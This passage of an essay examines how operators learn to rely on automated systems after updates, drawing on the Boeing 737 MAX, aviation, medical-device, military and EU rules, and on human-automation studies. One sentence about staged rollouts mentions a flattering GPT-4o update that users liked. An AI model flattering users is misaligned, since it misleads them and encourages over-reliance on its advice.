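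CBS News reports that Boeing assumed a pilot could respond to a false activation in about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and described the result as "catastrophic", but Boeing didn't tell the FAA or its customers.

MCAS was an incompatible update for pilots. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the stabiliser from pushing the nose down. Boeing disabled that safeguard whenever MCAS was active, so a reaction that experienced 737 pilots had good reason to trust no longer worked. They could not have learned this from the type rating, which hadn't changed, or from the manual.

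Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people (Axios, *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes*, 2020).

In November 2018, between the crashes, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual telling crews to handle a false MCAS activation with the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The Ethiopian crew knew to cut the electric power to the stabiliser and did so, but the aircraft was already flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser back by hand. They later restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

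Boeing designed MCAS on the assumption that ordinary pilots would correct a malfunction within seconds, but never gave them the chance to practise. Boeing and the FAA both put part of the blame on the pilots. That criticism has some merit, since a crew that kept its speed down would have found the plane easier to control.

Even after both crashes, the FAA was slow to require simulator practice with MCAS. In April 2019, an FAA board reviewed Boeing's proposed software fix and concluded in a draft report that pilots needed more instruction on MCAS but no extra simulator training (Insurance Journal, 2019). Boeing recommended simulator training in January 2020. By October, the FAA had drafted a requirement that each pilot see MCAS activate in a full flight simulator (AIN, 2020).

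The final rules of November 2020 covered more than MCAS. Every pilot must complete special ground and simulator training before flying the MAX. Airlines must teach how speed affects the force needed to move the stabiliser by hand, and pilots must practise dealing with a runaway stabiliser at least once every 36 months. They also train for single faults that set off several alarms at once. The FAA also added simulator training for pilots of the older Next Generation, because the aircraft share some of the systems involved. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each steep-angle event.

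The FAA didn't change the type rating, so a pilot moving from the Next Generation to the MAX still doesn't repeat the 100 hours of line flying. Requiring them would probably not have prevented the crashes. The House report cites 216 reports of failed or faulty angle-of-attack sensors in the US since 2004, or about 14 a year, while US airlines make millions of flights a year. A pilot could fly the MAX for her whole career without seeing a false MCAS activation. Pilots learn how automation normally behaves from line flying, and they can see a rare failure in a simulator if somebody already knows about it.

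The FAA's board could set a suitable level of training only for changes that Boeing described accurately. A 2020 law has since tightened the process. Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that the board must now test training on airline pilots with varying experience, from both US and foreign carriers. This makes it harder to base a rule on the reactions of unusually skilled pilots, but it does less to stop a manufacturer from leaving out information about a change.

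### Europe's plans for AI in the cockpit

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has begun to write rules for AI in aircraft. Its 2024 concept paper covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and excludes models that keep learning in service. An approved version would therefore stay the same until someone deliberately changed it. In November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal on AI trustworthiness, which includes requirements for human factors and for how developers train and test their models.

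European law already requires a manufacturer to get approval for a minimum pilot training syllabus along with its aircraft, and to revise the syllabus if a design change affects it. It will be hard to decide when a retrained model affects the syllabus. A new switch is easy to list in a table of differences, but a retrained model can look identical on the flight deck and fail in different weather from the old one. To set the right level of training, EASA would need to know the conditions in which the new model makes errors, as well as whether it makes fewer of them.

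### Medical devices that change by plan

Before 2022, a US manufacturer that significantly changed a medical device usually had to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. That suited devices that rarely changed. Congress then allowed a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and the FDA approves them together with the device.

The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts. Suppose a company sells software that flags possible cancers on mammograms.

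1. It lists the changes it intends to make, such as retraining the model on images from more hospitals or supporting another brand of scanner.
2. It sets out how it will make and test each change: which data it will use, how it will retrain the model, what results the new version must achieve, and how it will deliver the update.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

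The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application. The company can later release a listed change without applying again if it follows the plan and the new version passes the tests. A change outside the plan, such as using the software to diagnose a different disease, generally needs a new application.

The plan is a sensible way to get improvements to patients sooner, and it holds updates to tests that the manufacturer can't quietly loosen afterwards. But a version can pass a test of overall accuracy and still surprise the people who use it. Suppose the plan requires the software to find at least 90% of cancers. In a set of 1,000, the old version found 900 and the new one finds 920. The new version passes even if the old one found all 80 of the cancers that the new one misses. A radiologist who had learned where the old version was dependable would wrongly expect the new one to catch those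 80.

Users learn about a change mostly from the device's label. The 2022 law lets the FDA require labelling that users need to operate the device safely as it changes, and notification if the device doesn't work as the plan intended. The guidance recommends telling users that the device has an approved plan and that updates may alter its performance, its inputs or how they should use it. It also recommends that the company update the label to describe changes as it makes them. Such notice is better than none, but in aviation it would count only as Level A training.

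The guidance sets no minimum training or period of supervised use for clinicians, for either the first version or later ones. The FDA regulates devices rather than the practice of medicine, so hospitals decide how their staff learn to use a tool. The plan also doesn't cover every tool that doctors consult, because US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and the FDA has usually not reviewed the general chatbots that doctors open in a browser.

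In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. It recommends training staff on the AI tools they use in their own roles, including the tools' limitations, and monitoring the tools' performance after installation. The guidance is voluntary, so hospitals don't lose accreditation for ignoring it, and it doesn't specify how many supervised cases a clinician should complete.

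Trainee surgeons operate under supervision for years, and many hospitals require a surgeon to do a certain number of supervised operations before using a surgical robot alone. Hospitals could set a similar requirement for AI tools without waiting for a regulator, but the number of cases needed would make this difficult. A radiologist could learn how the software works from ten supervised mammograms, but would almost certainly see none of the cancers it misses.

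### Weapons that need retesting

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the department rewrote in January 2023. It requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force.

The 2023 text requires the military to provide training and doctrine, and to review them periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what a system's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions. The Patriot crews of 2003 lacked this kind of training. The text also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand and that show them the system's status.

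After a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, the directive requires the military to test further changes to make sure they haven't degraded its safety features. The military must run regression tests, which check that what used to work still works, and identify any new operating states the changes have created.

A list of new operating states would be a good basis for differences training, because instructors could learn from it what crews haven't seen before. But the directive doesn't require crews to retrain within a set time of an update, or to serve any supervised hours on the new version. The armed services' own certification rules for crews can partly make up for this, though certification didn't prepare the Patriot crews for the unexpected.

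The directive also covers only weapon systems. It does not apply to an analyst who uses a language model to summarise intelligence, or to most of what staff do on GenAI.mil. For those tools, the January 2026 memo matters more, because it sets a target of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act covers most sectors, but it excludes military uses and leaves aircraft largely to aviation law. It divides responsibility between *providers*, who develop a system or sell it under their name, and *deployers*, such as hospitals and banks, who use it.

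Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on AI literacy, has applied since 2 February 2025. Its original wording requires providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it, given the staff's experience and the setting in which the AI is used. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with one for governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy. Neither wording specifies hours of training or mentions new versions of a system, so a bank could comply with the original by giving its analysts a general course that never mentions the model they use.

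The duties for high-risk systems are more specific. These systems include many medical devices and tools that assess people's creditworthiness.

- Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it.
- Under Article 26, the deployer must give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
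- Under Article 43(4), the provider must have the system assessed again after a *substantial modification*, meaning one that it didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose.

The EU's amending legislation, the Digital Omnibus, postpones these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A European hospital that installs a new diagnostic tool in December 2026 therefore doesn't yet have to meet Article 26.

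Article 43(4) works much like the American plan for medical devices. If a system keeps learning after release, changes the provider specified in the initial assessment don't count as substantial. The instructions for use must describe these changes, so the deployer can at least expect them.

Article 26 by itself arguably requires retraining when a system changes. An operator who learned the old version may not have the necessary competence for the new one, in which case her employer would have to train her again.

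On that reading, she needs to understand the version she is using, whatever training she had before. But the article doesn't specify how much training is enough or how soon after an update it must happen, so an employer that sent its staff a short summary of the changes could claim to have complied.

### What a change restarts

| Rules | Must operators train? | Must they gain supervised or limited experience? | What does a change restart? |
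|---|---|---|---|
| US airlines, new type | Yes, and pass a test | Yes: supervised flights, 100 hours in 120 days and pairing limits | All of it |
| US airlines, new variation of the same type | Yes, at the level the FAA sets | Sometimes supervised flights, but no new 100 hours | Differences training |
| FDA change control plans | No minimum | No | The manufacturer's tests and an updated label |
| Joint Commission guidance | Recommended | No set amount | No set retraining |
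| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Yes, with no set hours | No set amount | Tests of the weapon |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No set amount | A new assessment, if the change is substantial |

Outside aviation, a change can require someone to test the system again, but none of these rules clearly requires anyone to give the operator time with the new version. Aviation requires training on the differences, but the 100 hours depend on whether the regulator classifies the aircraft as a new type.

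Most AI updates resemble a new variation of an aircraft more than a new type, because the name and the screen stay much the same. But a lot can change under a familiar name, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Under an approved plan, a manufacturer could update a radiologist's software five times in a year, and these rules wouldn't entitle her to a supervised case on any of the new versions.

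## Which training and release practices shorten the learning period?

Outside aviation, operators can't count on getting time to learn a new version, but employers and developers can help them learn more in the time they have. Employers can show operators a tool's failures before operators encounter them at work, and developers can change how and when new versions arrive. These practices help if operators accept more of the tool's correct advice and less of its wrong advice. Wariness alone isn't enough, because operators can trust a tool less without getting better at catching its mistakes.

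### Meeting failures in practice sessions

*Change in Mental Models of ADAS* (Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues, 2023), a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, tested 16 people who were new to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and distance from the car ahead. Each person did four simulator drives, about a week apart. Every drive included three common situations that the system can't handle, such as fog or a motorcyclist cutting in. Half of the drivers also encountered two rare ones in each drive, such as a car ahead straddling two lanes, while the other half passed harmless things like billboards instead.

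After each drive, the drivers rated 54 statements about the system as true or false. Those who had met rare failures scored an average of 8.1 out of a possible 15, and the others scored 5.8. The others needed all four sessions to match what the first group knew after one, so meeting rare failures shortened the learning period by about three weeks. The first group also met more failures per drive, but this can't fully explain the difference, because the others had met 12 failures by their fourth session, compared with five for the first group after one drive.

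Their driving didn't improve in the same way. In the common situations, which everyone met, the drivers who had also seen rare failures switched the system off 16% of the time, compared with 26% for the others. They knew more about the system's limits and trusted it less, but if anything they were more likely to leave it on when it couldn't cope. This could be chance, since each group had only eight drivers, or the common problems may have seemed minor to drivers who had seen the rare ones.

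Carney, Gaspar and Horrey (2022), in *Longer-term exposure vs training*, followed 39 people for six months after they bought cars with driver assistance. The owners' knowledge improved, mostly because they learned more about the systems' limitations, but it didn't reach the level of people in an earlier study who had received a short, thorough introduction. The owners' knowledge scores also didn't predict how they responded to failures in a simulator at the end of the six months. A good introduction can apparently teach people more about a system than six months of driving, but neither study shows that this knowledge improves reliance.

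Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), did find a change in behaviour. Engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail during an hour of practice, when it missed two of ten faults. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes.

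| | Warned only | Warned and saw failures in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | About three quarters | About three quarters |

The warned students learned nearly as much from one real failure as the others had learned from practice. Practice therefore let the others learn without going through that first failure, which could kill someone in a real control room.

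But the students became more careful only about the kind of error they had seen. Those who had seen the aid miss faults looked at the system's readings about a third more often while the aid was silent, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others did. In an earlier experiment at the same laboratory, people who saw wrong diagnoses in practice later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. A radiologist who practises on cancers that a tool missed may likewise learn little about its false alarms, so training should include both.

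Some students followed the wrong diagnosis even after looking at every reading they needed to disprove it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, suggest that such people either discount the contradictory evidence or look at it without taking it in. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that training can't prevent people from following automated aids uncritically. That fits the students' response to the wrong diagnosis but is too pessimistic about missed alarms, where an hour of practice made a large difference.

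The experiment doesn't show whether practice with failures also made students reject correct advice. In a study by Dhuliawala and colleagues, participants stayed cautious long after the AI made a few confident errors. Trainers who concentrate on failures should therefore also tell operators how rare those failures are.

### Teaching the error boundary

A trainer who knows where a tool fails could teach the pattern directly. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried to do this with nine examples. Their method assumes that someone facing a new case remembers similar examples from training and does what worked there, or falls back on habit if nothing similar comes to mind. A program picks the example that would prevent the most mistakes by such a person, adds it to the lesson, and repeats. If people learned exactly as the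 method assumes, then

mistakes prevented by the chosen examples ≥ (1 − 1/e) × mistakes prevented by the best possible examples,

where 1 − 1/e is about 63%.

Real people learned less reliably. The researchers built an AI that was always right about some topics and always wrong about others, and asked online workers to answer questions about short passages or let the AI answer. Fifty workers first took the lesson, which lasted about ten minutes. They wrote down a rule after each example, but only 25 worked out that the AI's accuracy depended on the topic. Those 25 scored 63 out of 100 on the test, compared with 54 for the other 25.

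Overall, the 50 workers who had the lesson did no better than the 50 who didn't (both groups scored about 58). The lesson helped them recognise when to answer for themselves, but not when to hand a question to the AI. They scored 51 on the questions they handed over, while the AI scored 47 on the whole test, so their choices were little better than random. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the workers who had the lesson, because only the other group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

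Many people had drawn the wrong rule from good examples, so the next version of the method stated the rule for them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, first recorded when people relied on an AI and when they were right without it. A program then found groups of cases in which people's habits made them less accurate, and a language model described each group, such as uncongested highways at night. In the lesson, people tried a case from each group, learned whether they and the AI were right, and read when to use or ignore the AI. They then repeated the cases they had got wrong.

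The researchers tested the lesson on two tasks, spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs and answering exam questions:

| Final answers that were right | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lesson | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after the lesson | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, rules on screen but no lesson | 81.4% | 69.8% |

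On the traffic-light task, the human-AI team did no better than either member alone without the lesson, but better than both with it, which takes some skill at choosing when to rely on the AI. A simpler lesson without the written rules produced 80.4%, though, and the difference between the two lessons could easily be due to chance. The lesson made no difference on the exam questions, perhaps because the AI was much better than the people and its explanations often indicated uncertainty.

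This method could suit tools that change often. If a hospital keeps a set of cases with its doctors' unaided answers, it can run each new version on the same cases and generate a new lesson. It would need to collect unaided answers again only if the doctors' own skill had changed. But it would have to record how they rely on the new version for the lesson to correct their actual habits.

### What experts want to know first

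Pathologists start with more relevant knowledge than online workers because they already know which cases are difficult. *Hello AI* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes interviews with 21 pathologists about what they wanted to know when they were first introduced to a diagnostic AI. The same team's *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (2021) describes their attempt to supply this information for a tool that grades prostate cancer.

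Standard accuracy figures didn't help the pathologists decide when to rely on the tool, because they didn't know how often they made the same mistakes themselves. They preferred advice that started from their own first impression. For example, the training slides told pathologists who were unsure between grade group 1 and the more serious grade group 2 to consider the tool's answer carefully if it was grade group 1, because the tool was better than general pathologists at telling the two apart. In feedback afterwards, the pathologists said this advice was the most useful part of the slides. They also wanted to know about mistakes no human would make, such as marking half of a gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy.

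The developers couldn't at first answer the pathologists' questions about how the tool handled crushed tissue and other difficult types of sample, because nobody had labelled the test images by sample type and expert labelling is expensive. The team added the labels only after the model stopped improving and they needed to find its weaknesses. A developer who updates a tool often could reuse such labels for every version, which would spread the cost.

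In one study, twenty pathologists used the slides, and AI help made their grading more accurate and faster. But the study compared grading with and without AI, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the slides.

Telling people about a tool's limits seems to do little to improve their calibration. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (May 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 418 members of the British public received one of five introductions to an AI that checks photographs of skin for cancer. Some people saw examples in which the AI was confident, unconfident or both. One group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's answer a lot. Disclosing this limit had small and inconsistent effects on how closely people's ratings matched the AI's accuracy, and the examples had almost none. People's ratings also did not become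 better calibrated over the 15 cases.

The researchers conclude that the cases people saw mattered far more than the introduction. On average, the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust was from the AI's accuracy, while the introduction explained about 3%. But if everyone gave similar ratings, people would look better calibrated just because they saw a set of cases on which the AI was more accurate. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the introduction about 5%. Participants never found out which answers were right, so it isn't surprising that they didn't improve. Because the experiment measured ratings, it can't show whether any introduction would have changed which advice people followed.

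Some training can carry over to a different system. In *Learning About Cockpit Automation*, Casner (2003) trained eight pilots on the automation in a small propeller aircraft, then tested them on a simulation of a jet's automation with no further instruction. They completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 54% for eight pilots without the training. They had little success with procedures that the small aircraft didn't have, and about half failed at a type of descent almost identical to one they knew. The test didn't measure whether pilots knew when to doubt the automation. The study supports teaching general principles once, but operators would still need to learn each new version's errors.

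### Test cases with known answers

After training, operators often learn late, or never, whether the tool was right. An employer can supply some of this missing feedback with *seeded test cases*, which are old cases with known answers mixed in with ordinary work. Airport security already uses this idea, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and immediately shows the screener whether she spotted them.

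A hospital could do the same with an AI tool by running the current version on a mammogram from three years ago, taken from a patient whose later history is known. The radiologist would see the image and the tool's advice, give her answer, and then learn whether she and the tool were right.

The doctor in the earlier example, who sees 40 patients a day and learns one outcome in five, checks an average of 0.4 cases a day from a group that makes up 5% of her patients. Two seeded cases a day from that group would raise this to 2.4. If her tool is wrong 2% of the time, she recognises an average of 0.16 errors a day, and one seeded error a day would raise this to 1.16.

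| What she needs to see | Without seeded cases | With two seeded cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 150 checked cases from the uncommon group | 375 working days | 63 working days, if both come from the group |
| 25 of the tool's errors | 156 working days | 22 working days, if one of the two is an error |

The extra cases would add 5% to her workload. The savings depend on her learning as much from a seeded case as from a real one, which none of the experiments above tested.

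The doctor needs a random sample of cases to learn how often the tool is wrong about a group, but to learn what its errors look like, she needs more errors than that sample would contain. The extra errors could make her think the tool is worse than it is. With one seeded error a day, the tool would be wrong in about 12% of the cases whose answers she learns, compared with 2% of her real cases. The hospital would have to tell her the real rate, or she might start rejecting good advice.

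Mozannar and colleagues also point out that if the developer trained the tool on the same old cases, it will do better on them than on new patients. The hospital also needs to keep seeded cases out of real patients' records, so that nobody orders treatment based on a three-year-old scan.

### Ways to release a new version

Developers could let people in high-stakes jobs keep the same version of an AI system for a set period, such as a year. If the doctor above needs 63 working days, or about 13 weeks, to learn how reliable the system is for an uncommon group with the help of seeded cases, she would have about 39 weeks left to use what she had learned. If each version lasted only ten weeks, it would be replaced before she finished learning.

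Delaying an update may leave a clinician using a worse model. Suppose a developer has a version that is right 98% of the time, but her hospital stays with one that is right 95% of the time. Over six months, or about 5,000 patients, the old version would give her 150 more wrong recommendations. Waiting makes sense only if she would miss fewer errors with the old version than with the new one.

A frozen version also keeps its known faults. If a tool sometimes recommends a dangerous dose, a hospital can't wait until next year for a repair, so any agreement to freeze a version needs an exception for urgent safety fixes. A fix to the model may change where its other errors occur. Developers could reduce this problem by repairing the surrounding software instead where possible.

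A developer can keep the old version available for a few months after releasing the new one. Operators can then switch when they have time to learn, and go back to the old version for urgent work. This would have helped the people who lost GPT-4o overnight in August 2025. But access to both versions doesn't ensure that people learn how they differ. The Civil War photo researchers in Mohanty and colleagues' second study had both for two weeks and disagreed about what had changed. Running both versions also costs more, and clinicians on the same ward may get different advice about the same patient without realising why.

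**Running the new version unseen.** A hospital can run the new version beside the old one for several weeks and record its answers without showing them to anyone. Penda did something similar with the silent alerts in its first study of AI Consult. For yes-or-no questions, staff can find new errors efficiently, because whenever the two versions disagree, exactly one is wrong. The update to the readmission classifier fixed 50 errors and introduced 20, so the two versions would disagree about 70 cases, and checking those would reveal all 20 new errors. Checking disagreements wouldn't reveal errors that both versions make, but experienced operators may already know about those.

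This gives trainers material from the hospital's own patients before anyone has to rely on the new version. It also delays the benefits, because if the new version finds a cancer that the old one missed, staff may not see the result for weeks. The hospital could have someone review serious disagreements the same day, but that would require extra staff, and the trial would no longer be completely unseen.

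Developers often use a staged rollout, releasing a new version to a few users before everyone else. This limits the harm from a bad update and lets later users learn from earlier ones. One doctor needs 75 weeks to collect 150 checked cases from an uncommon group, but ten doctors who pooled their records would need only seven and a half. They could then warn the other 90 doctors in their hospital group about any problems they found.

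To shorten the learning period, staged rollouts would have to record errors rather than general impressions. OpenAI tried its flattering April 2025 update of GPT-4o on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, before releasing it to everyone. A rollout that measures satisfaction can miss the changes that make operators rely on a tool too heavily. Staged rollouts also withhold a better model from most users while the first group tests it.

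**Release notes that list changed errors can shorten the learning period.** Current release notes mostly describe new features and average scores. It would be more useful to tell a doctor that the new version misses more fractures in children's wrists than the old one did, and to show her some of the X-rays. She could look through 20 such errors in less than an hour. Without the note, she could need 70 working days to encounter 11 of the new version's errors.

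Some evidence suggests that information about a system's reliability affects how people use it. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which people who knew how reliable a combat identification aid was relied on it more than people who didn't. But greater reliance doesn't show that they could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The students who had only a warning about the spacecraft's aid mostly overlooked its first missed fault, so a release note will probably work better if operators also practise on the examples. Writing the note requires test cases labelled by the kinds of patient or problem that operators recognise, as Cai and colleagues found. For a general-purpose language model, nobody could list every kind of task on which performance might have changed.

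### What new rules could require

David Sontag, who worked on both teaching experiments above, has suggested that doctors might have to do similar training before making treatment decisions with AI, according to Community Jameel's *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant*. Such a rule would cover the first version of a system that a doctor uses. To cover later versions, regulators would need to decide how large an update must be to require more training.

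A rule on when to retrain operators could depend on how many new errors an update introduces. The developer would run the old and new versions on the same cases and report how many the new version gets wrong that the old one got right. If there were more than, say, five such errors per 1,000 cases, employers would have to retrain operators before using the new version. A count is fairer than the share of errors that are new, because a version that made only two errors in 1,000 cases would score 100% on that measure if both were new. The rule would also reward developers for training updates to be compatible with the previous version.

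But measuring new errors reliably takes many thousands of cases with known answers. If the true rate is five new errors per 1,000 cases, a test on 1,000 cases will typically find anywhere from one to nine. The threshold may also be too easy to cross. In Sheng and Lu's tests of language models, even the most compatible update lost 2.6% of the old version's right answers. Operators who had to retrain after every update might soon click through the lessons without reading them. Developers would also have the same reason as Boeing had with the 737 MAX to play down changes, so someone independent should run the test.

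Regulators could also require a supervised period after major updates, modeled on the flights that new airline captains make with a check pilot. For the first two weeks, a second doctor might review a sample of decisions made with the new version. This would protect patients while the first doctor's knowledge of the tool is out of date, but it wouldn't teach her much about rare errors. If she handled 40 cases a day and the tool was wrong 2% of the time, she would see about eight errors in two weeks. If a new version arrived every ten weeks, she would spend a fifth of her time under supervision.

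Supervisors would also be hard to find, because at first nobody has used the new version for long. A staged rollout could provide some, if the first group of users supervised the next. That might work in a large hospital, but not in a clinic like Penda's, where clinical officers see patients without a doctor present. None of the experiments above tested a supervised period or a retraining requirement based on measured errors, so regulators would be wise to try both in a few hospitals first.

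Periodic reminders of a tool's limits would be much cheaper, and operators need them because they can forget limits they never encounter. In a 2013 simulator study by Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems, drivers gradually forgot limitations of adaptive cruise control that they had read about but not experienced. Cai and colleagues gave pathologists a short summary of the training slides each week for eight weeks, but didn't report a comparison with pathologists who got no reminders.

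The argument against requiring reminders is that people stop reading messages they have seen before, and that a reminder about an old version's faults can mislead operators once the developer has fixed them. An employer could instead insert an example of each important failure into operators' work every few months. The FAA already requires this kind of repeated practice for 737 MAX pilots. If an AI tool changes every ten weeks, the employer would have to check before each exercise that the current version still makes the mistake.
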